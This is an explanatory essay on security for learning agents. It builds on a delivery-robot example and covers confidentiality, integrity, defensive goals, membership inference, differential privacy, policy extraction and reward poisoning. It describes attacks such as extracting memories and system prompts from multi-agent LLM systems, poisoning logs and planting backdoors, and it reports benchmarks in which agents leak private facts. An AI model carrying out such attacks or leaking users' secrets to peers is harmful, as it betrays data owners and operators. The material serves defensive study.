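# Confidentiality, integrity and availability for learning agents, and how to detect, deter, prevent, deflect and recover from attacks

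## Learning agents, three protection goals and five defensive goals

Computer security protects computers, networks and the data on them against unauthorised use. Practitioners usually state three protection goals, called the CIA triad after their initials. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody can change the data without authorisation. Availability means that authorised people can use the data and the machines when they need to. Most of what a defender does about an attack falls under five defensive goals, which are to detect, deter, prevent, deflect and recover from it.

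Both lists come from work on files, databases and networks. A learning agent is a system that chooses actions by a rule, its policy, and changes that rule based on data or experience. This makes it harder to protect, because an attacker who cannot alter the policy directly may still be able to change it by altering the data the agent learns from. Two or more learning agents whose data, messages or actions affect one another form a multi-agent learning system, in which a false record that enters through one agent can reach all the others.

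### Five delivery robots

Suppose a courier company runs five delivery robots in a town centre. All five use the same routing policy, a trained neural network. During the day they send one another short congestion reports, such as "Mill Street blocked, 09:40". At night a server at the depot collects the day's logs and retrains the policy on them, and in the morning each robot downloads the new version.

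Robot $i$'s observation, $o_i$, is the information it has at a given moment: its position, its battery charge, the address on the parcel, the camera's estimate of the crowd ahead and the latest reports from the other four robots. Its action, $a_i$, is what it does next. At a junction, it can turn left, go straight on, turn right or wait. Its policy, $\pi_i(a \mid o)$, gives the probability that it takes action $a$ when its observation is $o$. For any one observation, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1.

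After each action the company's software computes a reward, a number that scores the result: say, plus 10 for a delivered parcel and minus 1 for every minute on the road. Learning from such scores is reinforcement learning, in which, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, put it, an agent interacts with an environment and learns a policy that maximises its reward. (Their report is the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute.) For the robots, the learning happens in one nightly step:

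$$\theta_{t+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_t, D_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the network's weights on day $t$, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns observations into probabilities. $D_t$ is that day's logs, a list of records of what a robot observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. All five robots load the same weights, so their policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_5$ are the same function, but they behave differently because they observe different streets. The index $i$ matters if somebody swaps the weights on one robot, because its policy can then differ from the others.

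The joint policy gives the probability of every combination of actions across the group. If each robot draws its action from its own observation alone, the joint policy is a product:

$$\pi(a_1, \dots, a_5 \mid o_1, \dots, o_5) = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$$

An example with invented numbers shows why the joint policy deserves separate attention. On an ordinary morning, each robot that reaches the market square takes Mill Street with probability 0.2, so the chance that all five choose it is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. If somebody forges a report that every other street is blocked, and this raises each robot's probability to 0.9, the chance that all five take Mill Street rises to $0.9^5$, about 59 per cent. The five robots can therefore jam the street even though none has malfunctioned and each has responded sensibly to the report it received.

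Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. They define a multi-agent system as any network of two or more autonomous agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. For example, a robot that stops across a narrow pavement changes the environment of the robot behind it without using a radio. They mainly have in mind agents that run on large general-purpose models and exchange free-form text, which is harder to secure than a report consisting of a street and a time.

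### What an attacker could target

The logs are the obvious target, since tomorrow's policy is learned from them. Rewards are part of the logs but need a separate entry, because a false reward can make a robot learn the wrong behavior even when the rest of the journey is recorded accurately. An attacker can also corrupt the observations, by tampering with a camera or by arranging the street in front of it. Messages become part of the receiving robot's observation too, but they come from a peer, which may deliberately send false ones. A robot's memory is whatever it carries from one moment to the next, such as a running map of closed streets.

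That leaves the model weights and the policy's behaviour, which are easy to confuse. The weights are a file, with copies at the depot and on each robot. The behaviour is what the robots do in each situation, which anyone can watch from the pavement. A rival courier who stages a hundred small obstructions and notes which way the robots turn learns something about the policy without opening the file.

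Which of these targets matter depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities an attacker might have against a predictive model: control over some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it meets after deployment, or the source code, and the ability to query the model. They list control over the labels on training examples separately. In the robots' town, a passer-by who leaves cardboard boxes on the pavement controls inputs, and a contractor with an account on the depot server may control training data, parameters and code. Because the robots log what they see, the boxes may also end up in the training data, so the passer-by can influence training as well.

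How much an attacker knows about the system is a separate variable. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. Grey-box attacks fall in between. The white-box assumption is often unrealistic, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers use it to test a system against the worst case, which includes an attacker who knows about the defences.

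### The three protection goals for stored information and for agents

For stored information, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give definitions close to the standard ones. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the information, and availability means that legitimate users can reach systems and information when they need them. Integrity means that nobody can alter or corrupt the data "without detection", so a detected change does not violate it. A digital signature on a congestion report provides integrity in this sense. Somebody can still alter the report in transit, but the receiving robot will find that the signature no longer matches and can discard the report.

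The table restates each goal for the seven targets.

| Target | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Outsiders cannot read addresses and routes | Each record matches what the robot observed and did | The nightly training run gets the full day's logs |
| Rewards | Outsiders cannot learn how the company scores journeys | Each reward follows from the company's formula and a true record | Every finished journey gets its score |
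| Observations | Outsiders cannot tap the camera feed | Readings reflect the street as it is | Readings arrive in time for the next action |
| Messages | Only the other robots can read a report | A report arrives as its sender wrote it, and the sender wrote it honestly | Reports arrive while they are still useful |
| Memory | Nobody can read the stored map off a robot | Only the robot's own software updates the map | The map survives a restart |
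| Model weights | Outsiders cannot copy the file | Every robot runs the version that the depot released | Every robot can load a working version |
| Behaviour | Watching or querying the robots gives away neither the training data nor a copy of the policy | The robots act as the company intends, including in odd situations | The robots keep delivering parcels at a useful rate |

Most of the table is ordinary information security applied to robots, but the last row is different. Encryption and access control can keep the weights file secret while attackers still learn how the policy behaves. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can keep data confidential throughout training, but an attacker who queries the finished model may still extract information about that data. Integrity can mean that the data is unaltered or that the behaviour is correct, and an untouched file can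 hold a policy that somebody poisoned before the depot released it. Availability has a similar ambiguity, since all five robots can be switched on, charged and connected while the policy sends them in circles.

### How the triad reached learning systems

The triad developed gradually. In a 1975 survey of how to protect information in computers, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, a classification they credited to earlier specialists. InformIT's *Is There a Security Problem in Computing?*, the opening chapter of an edition of the Pfleegers' textbook *Security in Computing*, later called confidentiality, integrity and availability "the goals of secure computing".

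Machine-learning security began with two of the three protection goals, integrity and availability. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins, and describes attacks on it along three axes. The first is whether an attack is causative, influencing the training data, or exploratory, probing the finished learner without affecting its training. The second is whether the attacker targets a few chosen inputs or any that will work. The third is whether the attack violates integrity or availability, which the paper defines by the learner's mistakes. An integrity attack gets a break-in classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false alarms and misses, that the system becomes effectively unusable, perhaps so much that the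 administrator turns it off.

Availability means something different for a learner, which can keep running while its answers are worthless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the words in a user's mail. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, those words count against every legitimate message that contains them, and a user who keeps losing real mail is likely to disable the filter. The attack was highly effective even when the attacker's messages made up a small percentage of the training set. The robots also retrain on a schedule, so anyone who can get bad records into a day's logs has a similar opportunity. Barreno and colleagues had warned that a learner which trains continuously gives an attacker a chance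 to influence how it changes, and that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues later added confidentiality, under the name "privacy", as a third type of violation, and noted that the earlier taxonomy had not captured it. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learner and compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Vassilev and colleagues kept the name in the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks on predictive systems by three goals, availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. They explain that researchers in this field tend to use "privacy" for both theft of the model itself, such as its weights or architecture, and exposure of the data behind it. For the robots, "confidentiality" is the better word, because a copied routing policy harms the company whether or not it reveals anything about a customer.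 The NIST taxonomy also has a fourth class for generative systems, misuse, which is one reason to doubt that the triad is complete.

The definitions based on false alarms and misses suit a detector but not a delivery robot. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) gives definitions that apply to both. An attack on integrity induces outputs or behaviours that the attacker chooses. If those behaviours keep users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system's features, it is an attack on availability. A poisoned log that makes the robots avoid one competitor's street is therefore an attack on integrity, while one that makes them hesitate at every junction is an attack on availability. Because the technique can be the same in both cases, Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning under both headings and classify attacks by the attacker's goal.

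According to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), availability only makes sense for a whole system, though it may depend on the integrity of the learned part. In the paper's example, a network controller relies on a learned intrusion detector. If an attacker can corrupt the detector's judgements, the controller and the entire network may go down. For the robots, on-time delivery is a property of the company's service, and the policy is one of several components that can disrupt it.

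Researchers working on multi-agent systems are the most recent to take up the subject. In 2023, Schroeder de Witt, Milani and colleagues organised a workshop, *Multi-Agent Security*, at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) dates the introduction of the field to that workshop. It keeps the triad as the core goals but argues that familiar tools, such as encryption and access control, fit groups of agents imperfectly because their designers assumed stable, well-defined identities. Most present deployments let agents borrow the credentials of a person or a service account, and when one agent delegates a task to a second and the second to a third, it may become impossible to tell which of them acted. If the five robots all logged in to the depot server under one account, a signed log entry would prove that one of them wrote it, but not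 which one.

### The five defensive goals

The protection goals describe a condition of the system, while the defensive goals describe what a defence does to an attack. The clearest way to tell the defensive goals apart is by when each one acts.

Deterrence comes first and discourages attackers from trying, by making an attack seem to require too many resources, carry too much risk or offer too little reward. Prevention blocks the attack or closes the weakness it needs. Deflection diverts the attack to another target, typically a decoy that looks valuable but has little value. Detection identifies attacks that are under way or have already happened. Recovery comes last and returns the system to a state the defender trusts.

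Take the rival courier who wants the robots out of Mill Street and plans to forge congestion reports:

- If the company makes it known that it traces forged reports and sues, the rival may decide against it. That is deterrence.
- If robots accept only reports that carry a valid signature, a forgery from outside fails. That is prevention.
- A fake report channel, left easy to find and connected to nothing, may absorb the rival's effort. That is deflection.
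- A check that compares each report with the speed of the robots actually in that street may catch the lie. That is detection.
- If the forgeries have already entered a night's training, the company can go back to a checkpoint, a saved earlier version of the policy, and retrain on clean logs. That is recovery.

Deterrence and prevention are the defensive goals most often confused with each other, partly because textbook definitions separate them by degree, with prevention blocking an attack and deterrence making it harder but not impossible. An attacker needs a method, an opportunity and a motive. Prevention removes the method or the opportunity, while deterrence weakens the motive, so a measure that makes an attack harder deters only attackers who know about it. The signature scheme may both prevent and deter an attack if the rival has heard of it.

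A rough formula for the expected loss over some period shows what each goal contributes:

$$E[\text{loss}] = p_{\text{try}} \cdot p_{\text{real}} \cdot p_{\text{succeed}} \cdot c\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{recover}})$$

Deterrence lowers the first factor, the probability that somebody attempts an attack. Deflection lowers the second, the probability that the attempt goes to the real system and not to a decoy. Prevention lowers the third, the probability that an attempt on the real system succeeds. The cost per day of a successful attack is $c$. Detection shortens $T_{\text{detect}}$, the number of days until the defender notices the attack, and a good recovery plan shortens $T_{\text{recover}}$.

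With invented monthly figures of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the probability of a successful attack is 0.1. If the attack costs £2,000 a day, goes unnoticed for four days and takes one more to repair, the expected loss is £1,000 a month. Noticing it after two days would reduce the expected loss to £600, while halving the probability of an attempt instead would reduce it to £500. The factors are not independent, since a visible detector may also deter attackers, and an attacker who is blocked one way may try another. The formula also assumes that damage builds up day by day and stops with the repair. That is reasonable for a poisoned policy or a jammed fleet, but wrong for a leaked list of customers' addresses, where most of the harm may be done on the first day and no repair makes the list secret again.

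The five defensive goals resemble an earlier taxonomy of anti-intrusion techniques, which Lawrence Halme and Kenneth Bauer published in 1995. It had six categories, which did not include recovery: prevention, preemption (acting against a likely attacker before the attack), deterrence, deflection, detection and countermeasures (automatic responses to an intrusion in progress). Computer-security students now usually learn a list that also has six entries, but includes recovery and omits preemption: prevent, deter, deflect (usually pictured as leading the intruder into a mock-up of the real system), mitigate, detect and recover. Removing mitigation, which means reducing an attack's impact, gives the five goals. Little is lost, because measures that limit damage are either set up before the attack, alongside prevention, or used afterwards as part of recovery.

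All of this is general computer security, worked out for machines that do not learn. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues discussed defences for learners that come close to three of the five defensive goals, namely prevention, detection and deflection. They proposed penalising complicated hypotheses during training, so that an attacker has less room to distort the result. They also proposed testing the learner on known intrusions after each training run to detect tampering, and making the attacker believe that the learner had never seen a particular intrusion, so that anyone who then tried it would reveal themselves. Their discussion of defences has no counterpart to recovery, and they called it speculative, with its effectiveness in practice a topic for future research.

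## Confidentiality: what others can learn from an agent

Even if encryption keeps the robots' logs, messages and weights secret, the robots still drive through the town in public. Anyone who watches their actions can infer their observations, including private ones such as reports from other robots.

Suppose that a robot bound for the station normally takes Church Lane with probability 0.8, but only with probability 0.1 if another robot has reported the lane blocked. An observer who cannot read the reports thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has sent one. Then a robot avoids the lane. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened:

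$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 0.5$$

Odds of 0.5 are a probability of 33 per cent. If a second robot also avoids the lane, and the two choose independently once they have the report, the odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the leak is hard to avoid. To stop it completely, the robots would have to take Church Lane equally often whether or not it was blocked, which would make the report useless to them.

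### Training records

The same policy also retains information about the logs it was trained on. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones. In membership inference, an attacker uses this difference to try to work out whether the training data included a particular record. For example, an attacker who has guessed the details of a delivery to a clinic could check whether it took place.

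Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on robot policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. They fine-tuned each model on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks and held back the other half. In one attack, they gave the model the image $o$ and instruction $x$ from a candidate record and scored how close its action came to the recorded action $a$:

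$$s(o, x, a) = -\lVert f_\theta(o, x) - a \rVert_1$$

Here $f_\theta(o,x)$ is the model's action, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in each component of the movement. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign that the model was trained on the record.

The usual measure of such an attack is its AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the attack reached 0.92 on the model OpenVLA and 0.97 on π0-fast. When Peng and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of outside records, it identified 70 per cent of OpenVLA's training records. The attack did not need the model's internal probabilities, and an attack that used them to score the recorded action did worse on OpenVLA, at 0.81.

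Whole trajectories revealed more than single steps. A model may reproduce demonstrations from its training data more steadily than new ones, so Peng and colleagues fed it a demonstration's images in order and measured how smoothly its actions followed one another. On OpenVLA, this distinguished training demonstrations from new ones with an AUC of 0.999, and the attacker did not need to know the recorded actions.

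These are strong results, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Developers often fine-tune such models with many passes over a small dataset, which encourages memorisation. The attacker could also submit any image and instruction, whereas a passer-by would have to recreate the street scene that the robot's camera recorded. An attack based on the model's confidence fell to roughly chance when the researchers replaced the original instruction with a generic question.

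Those policies learned by imitating demonstrations. The question also applies to a reinforcement learner that trains on a stored batch of journeys, as the depot's nightly run does. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, thought it did not apply to reinforcement learners, because they gather their data as they train. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack on a learner trained on stored data. The attack can test journeys individually or collectively. Successive steps of a journey depend on one another, and a successful attack has to use that dependence.

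Researchers disagree about how much membership inference matters. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set out the conditions under which it would be a real threat, review representative attacks and conclude that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. They warn that developers who use it to measure privacy may overestimate the risk and adopt defences that needlessly worsen the model.

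Base rates are one reason to take that seriously. Suppose a snoop tests 1,000 guessed journeys, of which one is real. An attack that catches 70 per cent of real journeys and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about ten false ones, so a flagged journey has only about a 7 per cent chance of being real. The attack is much more dangerous when used by someone who already has good grounds for suspicion.

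Extraction is a worse leak because the attacker gets training data out of the model without needing a candidate record. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that attackers have used careful queries to extract personal data from language models' training sets. A routing policy is less likely to leak data this way, since it outputs one of four moves at a junction, while a language model can output an address word for word.

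### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training record. The usual method caps how far any one record can move the weights during training and then adds random noise.

Let $M$ be the randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of logs that are identical except that one of them has a single extra log. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

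$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The condition must hold whichever of the two sets has the extra log. A small $\varepsilon$ means training is almost as likely to produce any given model with the log as without it. The $\delta$ term allows for rare failures, but it must be very small, because a procedure that picked one of $n$ logs at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$.

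With $\delta = 0$, the definition puts a ceiling on an observer's belief. Suppose the observer sees the trained model $m$ and knows every log except whether the company used one particular log. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{used} \mid m]}{\Pr[\text{not used} \mid m]} = \frac{\Pr[m \mid \text{used}]}{\Pr[m \mid \text{not used}]} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{used}]}{\Pr[\text{not used}]} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{used}]}{\Pr[\text{not used}]}$$

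An observer who starts at 50 per cent has prior odds of 1, so the final odds are at most $e^\varepsilon$ and the final probability is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The ceiling is lower for an observer who starts with less reason to believe that the company used the log:

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
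| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

A real attack may learn far less than the differential privacy bound allows. A model trained with $\varepsilon = 8$ may leak very little in practice, but the definition alone guarantees almost no privacy at that value.

The guarantee covers anything computed from the model without going back to the logs, including every turn the robots make. It therefore limits membership inference both by a rival who watches from the pavement and by a thief who has the weights. It does not cover what the robots observe today, so the attack in the Church Lane example works just as well against a differentially private policy.

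The guarantee also applies to each log separately. If a customer has $k$ deliveries in the data, the protection for that customer weakens to $k\varepsilon$. Eight deliveries at $\varepsilon = 1$ raise the ceiling back to 99.97 per cent. To protect customers, a company has to treat all the data from one customer as a single record, which requires more noise. It has to do this before it releases the model, because it cannot undo a leak.

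### Maps, policies and rewards

Differential privacy does not hide information that many logs share, such as the layout of the place where an agent trained, because removing one log barely changes that information. Pan and colleagues recovered floor plans from reinforcement learning agents trained to navigate grid maps modelled on real buildings. Each agent sensed distances in eight directions and could move one square or stay put. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for standing still or hitting an obstacle.

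The attackers could query the policy but not read its weights. They began with random floor plans that obeyed common-sense rules, such as having exactly one goal and connecting all the free squares. For each plan, they trained a new policy and scored how closely its actions matched the target policy's. They kept the best plans, combined pairs of them, made random changes and repeated the process. On agents trained with policy gradient, a common method, the attack recovered an average of 95.83 per cent of the floor plan.

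Pan and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, who knew the reward function and the possible observations and actions. Different floor plans can produce the same policy, so even this attacker can't be sure of recovering the exact floor plan. The attack works because agents tend to memorise the environments they trained in. In a separate demonstration, an agent with an overhead view of its grid kept walking around obstacles after the researchers had removed them all.

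An attacker may prefer to copy the policy itself. This takes a set of observations paired with the actions that followed, $(o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_n, a_n)$. The attacker then trains a new network, with weights $\phi$, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\phi} = \arg\max_{\phi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\phi}(a_k \mid o_k)$$

By staging a hundred small obstructions, the rival courier from the previous section can estimate fairly well how the robots respond to one situation. If the true probability of a left turn is 0.2, the standard error after 100 trials is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.12 and 0.28. But there are thousands of situations, and the rival sees only part of what the robot observes. A robot that turns left because its battery is low looks the same from the pavement as one that turns left because of a crowd.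 The rival's copy of the policy will be most accurate on the streets the rival has watched, and may fail badly elsewhere. An attacker who can query the policy directly avoids much of this trouble by choosing the observations.

Developers of language models deliberately copy behaviour from a teacher model to a student model, a process called distillation. *Leaky Students* (2026) cites earlier evidence that distillation can reveal which records were in either model's training data. Its own experiments concern on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. Information about which records were used in training still leaked when the attacker could see only text. The paper also evaluates differentially private fine-tuning as a defence and compares the gain in privacy with the loss of usefulness.

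The agent's reward is also a secret, which an observer can try to infer through inverse reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the reward that best explains the agent's behaviour. In the standard version of the problem, as Pan and colleagues describe it, the observer knows the possible states and actions, knows how each action changes the state, and has demonstrations by an agent that acts optimally. More than one reward can explain the same behaviour. If the courier company doubled every reward and penalty, the best routes would stay the same, so the observer can learn at most how the company weighs one thing against another.

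That can still be valuable. Suppose the company has a secret penalty for driving past the school gates. The robots will take a four-minute detour to avoid the gates, but never a five-minute one. An observer can conclude that the penalty is equivalent to between four and five extra minutes on the road. If the observer also knows that the robots lose 1 point per minute, the penalty is between 4 and 5 points. A rival could use this to predict the robots' routes on streets where nobody has watched them, or to work out how long a delay would make them switch to another street.

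An observer needs to know the map to infer the reward, and an attacker needs to know the reward to recover the map the way Pan and colleagues did. Which of the two is at risk depends on where the agent works. A town's street map is public, so the delivery robots are more likely to reveal the company's priorities. The reward of a robot inside a client's building is easy to guess, so the robot is more likely to reveal the floor plan, which is secret.

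### Messages and shared memory

Encryption protects a message from outsiders but not from its recipient, who may be the attacker or may pass the contents on. The robots' short congestion reports can carry little secret information, but agents that run on language models can put anything they know into free-text messages. Ko and colleagues argue that such an agent may be harmless on its own but give away secrets when an untrusted peer from another organisation writes to it. Their position paper contains no measurements, but several experiments support the point for language-model agents. Those experiments provide little evidence about reinforcement learners that exchange short reports in a fixed format.

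*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment in which language-model agents cooperate through shared message boards. In the confidentiality test, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini had to schedule meetings. One agent shared private details with a second, which had been instructed not to reveal private information about any other agent. A third agent then tried to get the details from the second. A language model scored each answer as fully accurate, partly accurate or wrong, and the attack reached 100 per cent accuracy. The instruction failed to protect the details, but the test used only one small and now old model, and the paper's main text does not give the number of trials.

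In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They studied hop-by-hop delegation, in which each agent does part of a task, then chooses another agent and hands over the rest. Each agent remembers earlier tasks and retrieves the most relevant ones when deciding what to do next. Teams of four agents first trained on 20 tasks, each of which required combining facts held by different agents. They were then tested on 20 new tasks, five times each, with one randomly chosen agent as the attacker.

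The attacker simply asked for what it wanted as part of the work it handed over. Laws and colleagues measured leakage by how closely the text that the attacker obtained matched the original:

| What the attacker wanted | Leakage, gpt-6.1-sol | Leakage, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's relevant memories | 94% | 55% |
| All the other agents' relevant memories | 93% | 55% |
| The name of the underlying model | 66% | 52% |
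| The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) | 1% | 33% |

The averages cover only runs in which the task reached the attacker. For theft of one agent's memories, the task reached the attacker in 72 per cent of runs with gpt-6.1-sol and 51 per cent with Qwen. Counting the other runs as zero lowers the average leakage to about 68 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol and 28 per cent for Qwen. The first two rows also cover only the memories that an agent had retrieved for its current task, so they do not show that an attacker can extract every stored memory.

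The stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol, protected its system prompt almost perfectly but revealed nearly all the relevant memories. Laws and colleagues think its developers trained it to refuse requests for system prompts. If so, a model can learn to protect one type of secret without learning to protect others. Qwen leaked fewer memories because it refused more often, but when it complied it leaked about as many as gpt-6.1-sol. The thefts would have been hard to notice from the teams' results. Teams using gpt-6.1-sol solved 83 to 90 per cent of the tasks when under attack and 91 per cent without an attacker.

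The researchers used AgentNet, a system that let agents read their neighbours' memories when choosing whom to delegate to. They had to switch this feature off before running the test. Doing so made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the agents had been exposing their memories for no apparent benefit.

Agents also leak private information when no one is attacking them. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, set up 200 negotiations in which three to seven agents each held private facts that mattered to the outcome. In one version, the instructions specified which facts were private and the penalty for revealing them. In the other, the agents had to work this out themselves. GPT-5 then judged which private facts could be inferred from the transcripts.

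Agents running on GPT-5 leaked 25.0 per cent of the private facts when told what was private and 35.1 per cent when not told. (The paper's results table gives 25.0 per cent for agents that were told, but its abstract gives 35.1.) For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 50.7 and 56.0 per cent. Most of these leaks were hints. When told what was private, GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0 per cent of the facts in full. Task scores tended to rise with leakage, which makes sense when the private facts are part of the problem being negotiated.

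*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gives agents tasks that can all be solved without revealing anything inappropriate. The benchmark has 265 workplace scenarios in which several users share one system of agents, and it records which facts each user may see. Recent models still leaked. Across eight models and three ways of organising the agents, between 79.6 and 100 per cent of runs either leaked something or failed to gather a fact that the task required. The 100 per cent figure includes every run with a single shared agent, because the benchmark counts that arrangement as exposing everything to everyone.

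A single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 0.2 per cent of personal facts unrelated to its task, but 35.7 per cent of private details attached to a fact it needed for the task. Similarly, if the robots wrote free text, one that told the others Mill Street is blocked, which is useful to them, might also disclose that it is late with a patient's insulin as a result.

Shared memory increased leaks. Gupta and colleagues, again using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave each agent a private store and access to a common one. The agents gathered more of the facts they needed and sent fewer messages, but they also wrote private facts where other users' agents could read them. The share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user was 14.9 to 28.0 per cent without shared memory and 35.6 to 50.0 per cent with it, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. A central record of every message, which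 a defender may want for monitoring, would be another store of this type.

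## Integrity: manipulated data, messages and policies

Integrity has two meanings, and they ask different things of a defender. In the strict meaning, nobody makes an unauthorised change. In the weaker meaning, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use for data, nobody makes such a change without detection. Suppose one robot sends the report $x$ and another receives $x'$. Strict integrity requires $x' = x$. The weaker meaning only requires that an altered report hardly ever passes the receiver's check:

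$$\Pr[x' \neq x \text{ and the check accepts } x'] \le \eta$$

Here $\eta$ is very small. The digital signatures described earlier achieve this. They do not achieve strict integrity, since somebody with a radio transmitter can still garble every report. The robots would then have to drive without reports, so the attack would damage availability instead.

### Unaltered policies can be corrupt

The weaker meaning also works for the policy file. The depot can sign the new weights every morning, and each robot can check the signature before loading them. If somebody swaps the file on one robot, the check fails. Without a check, the swap would change that robot's behaviour until its next download.

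An attacker who put false records into the previous day's logs does not need to alter the policy file. The depot trains a policy on those records and signs it, so all five robots load a corrupt policy with a valid signature.

A message has an original to compare it with. For a policy, the nearest equivalent is the one that the same training would have produced from honest logs:

$$\theta^*_{t+1} = \text{Train}(\theta_t, D^*_t)$$

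$D^*_t$ stands for the logs as they would have been without the attacker. A policy has integrity in this sense if it behaves as one with weights $\theta^*_{t+1}$ would. Nobody has $D^*_t$, so the company can't train a clean policy on it for comparison. Training also involves random choices, so two honest runs produce different weights, and a difference in weights doesn't prove tampering. The company has to judge the policy by testing its behaviour, and whether it detects a change depends on the tests it chooses. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain backdoors.

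In the formula, each night's training starts from the previous night's weights, so today's policy is only as trustworthy as the logs, rewards and training code from every earlier night. Deleting a false record from the logs does not undo its effect on the policy.

### Poisoned logs and rewards

Poisoning is the manipulation of the data or rewards an agent learns from. In a simplified version of the robots' training, the depot keeps a running average of the reward on each street, and the robots prefer the street with the higher average. After 100 journeys on each street, Mill Street averages 6 points and Church Lane 5.

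A delivered parcel earns 10 points. If an attacker gets the depot to score $k$ of the Mill Street deliveries as failures, the street's average falls by $10k/100$. With $k = 11$, the average drops to 4.9 and the robots switch to Church Lane. Only the rewards in the logs are false; the records of where each robot went and what it saw are still correct.

False journeys can do the same with fewer records. Suppose the attacker adds five Mill Street deliveries that never happened, each supposedly lasting 30 minutes. At 1 point lost per minute, each scores $10 - 30 = -20$, and the average becomes

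$$\frac{100 \times 6 + 5 \times (-20)}{105} \approx 4.76$$

Five records can outweigh a hundred because a single extreme value can move an average as far as the attacker likes. Robust aggregation is a preventive method that limits how much any one record can affect the result.

The false records may also affect the robots for longer than the company expects. Once the robots avoid Mill Street, they stop making the real journeys that would correct its average. If they still try the street twice a day to see whether it has improved, and each real journey earns 6 points, they need 26 journeys to bring the average back above 5, which takes 13 days. If they never try it, the average never recovers. False records that made Mill Street look too good would lose their effect sooner, because the robots would go there and log the delays.

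Poisoned data that teach an agent to avoid something tend to have a lasting effect, because the agent then gathers little experience that could correct the error. A backdoor may persist for a similar reason, since honest data rarely contain the trigger and training on them does little to remove the planted response.

### How much poison an attack needs

The amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the aim. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage. They trained language models on text with a known share of poison, $\varepsilon$, and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of words among which the model is undecided at each step, so lower is better. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law:

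$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

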